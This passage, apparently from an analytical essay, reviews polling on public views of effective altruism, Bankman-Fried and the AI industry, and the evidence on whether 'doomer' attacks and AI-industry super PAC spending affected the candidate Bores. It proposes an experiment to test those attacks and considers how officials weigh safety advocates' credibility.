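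Among those who knew the movement, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. These figures are rough because this group was only 1 to 2 per cent of the sample, or about 55 to 110 people. Those who had heard of FTX gave the movement lower ratings, as the credibility explanation predicts, but people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in many ways.

Most people who had never heard of effective altruism also responded positively to a short description of it (57 per cent, against 7 per cent who responded negatively). The description stressed charity, mentioned AI only as one of several risks and left out Bankman-Fried, so people could have answered very differently after a hostile campaign. Positive responses had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans. This is the only decline in the movement's public standing that these surveys measured,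 and it came before Leading the Future existed.

Bankman-Fried was better known than effective altruism, but only 20 per cent of adults said they had heard of him, down two points from 2024. The share was probably higher in Manhattan, because awareness of the movement rises with income and education. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published results from a 2026 survey, so it is unclear whether a year of attacks on "doomers" made the movement better known or less popular.

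Public distrust of the AI industry was much clearer. A CBS News (2026) poll conducted on 13–15 May found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. Distrust of the companies could hurt either super PAC network, since voters may not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

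### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested attacks on a candidate for having ties to effective altruists or support from AI investors. Claims that the "doomer" framing hurt Bores, or that it backfired, therefore lack direct evidence.

Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) comes closest to measuring how voters react to outside money. Its April survey of 2,035 adults (the sample size is from Guavy) offered hypothetical pairs of candidates. Respondents were much less likely to pick a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules on AI and technology companies. (The polling firm, Public First, has no connection with the super PAC network.) The question tested reactions to the groups' aims, and the published results do not mention telling respondents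 who funded the groups. Few voters would have recognised the groups in real races, since only 9 per cent had heard of Leading the Future.

In a randomised experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one AI policy, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making companies liable for harm to children won support from both parties' voters. Blocking state AI laws was less popular, although Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about it. The researchers acknowledge that people are poor at predicting how they will vote, but random assignment makes the comparison between policies more reliable than the level of support for any one policy.

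The same method could test the attacks on Bores. Researchers could describe the same candidate to everyone and tell randomly chosen groups that effective altruists, AI investors or nobody in particular supported him. They would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 2.5 points, roughly what would have changed the result in Manhattan. That is affordable in a national online survey but impractical among the primary voters of one congressional district.

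### Voters and officials

Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the AI industry's spending. A member who acted on that fear would vote with the safety advocates even if he distrusted them. An official who respects the advocates' expertise may still oppose their bill because the White House does.

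Officials also know things about the advocates that the public does not. A congressional aide may have met effective altruists at work, read their forecasts, or known colleagues whose fellowships Open Philanthropy helped pay for. The movement could have lost its credibility in Washington after FTX collapsed without this showing up in a national poll, because 98 per cent of the people polled could not say what effective altruism was. Sacks's attacks on the movement's donors show that at least one presidential adviser was hostile, but he was an AI investor, and his opinion is weak evidence of anyone else's.

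The advocates' reputation with officials probably matters most when voters are paying least attention. Only 4 per cent of voters named AI among their two main issues, so a governor could remove the deployment ban from a bill like the RAISE Act at little electoral risk. She would then decide mainly on the advice of people she trusted. Finding out whether those people included the advocates would require interviews with officials and their staff.
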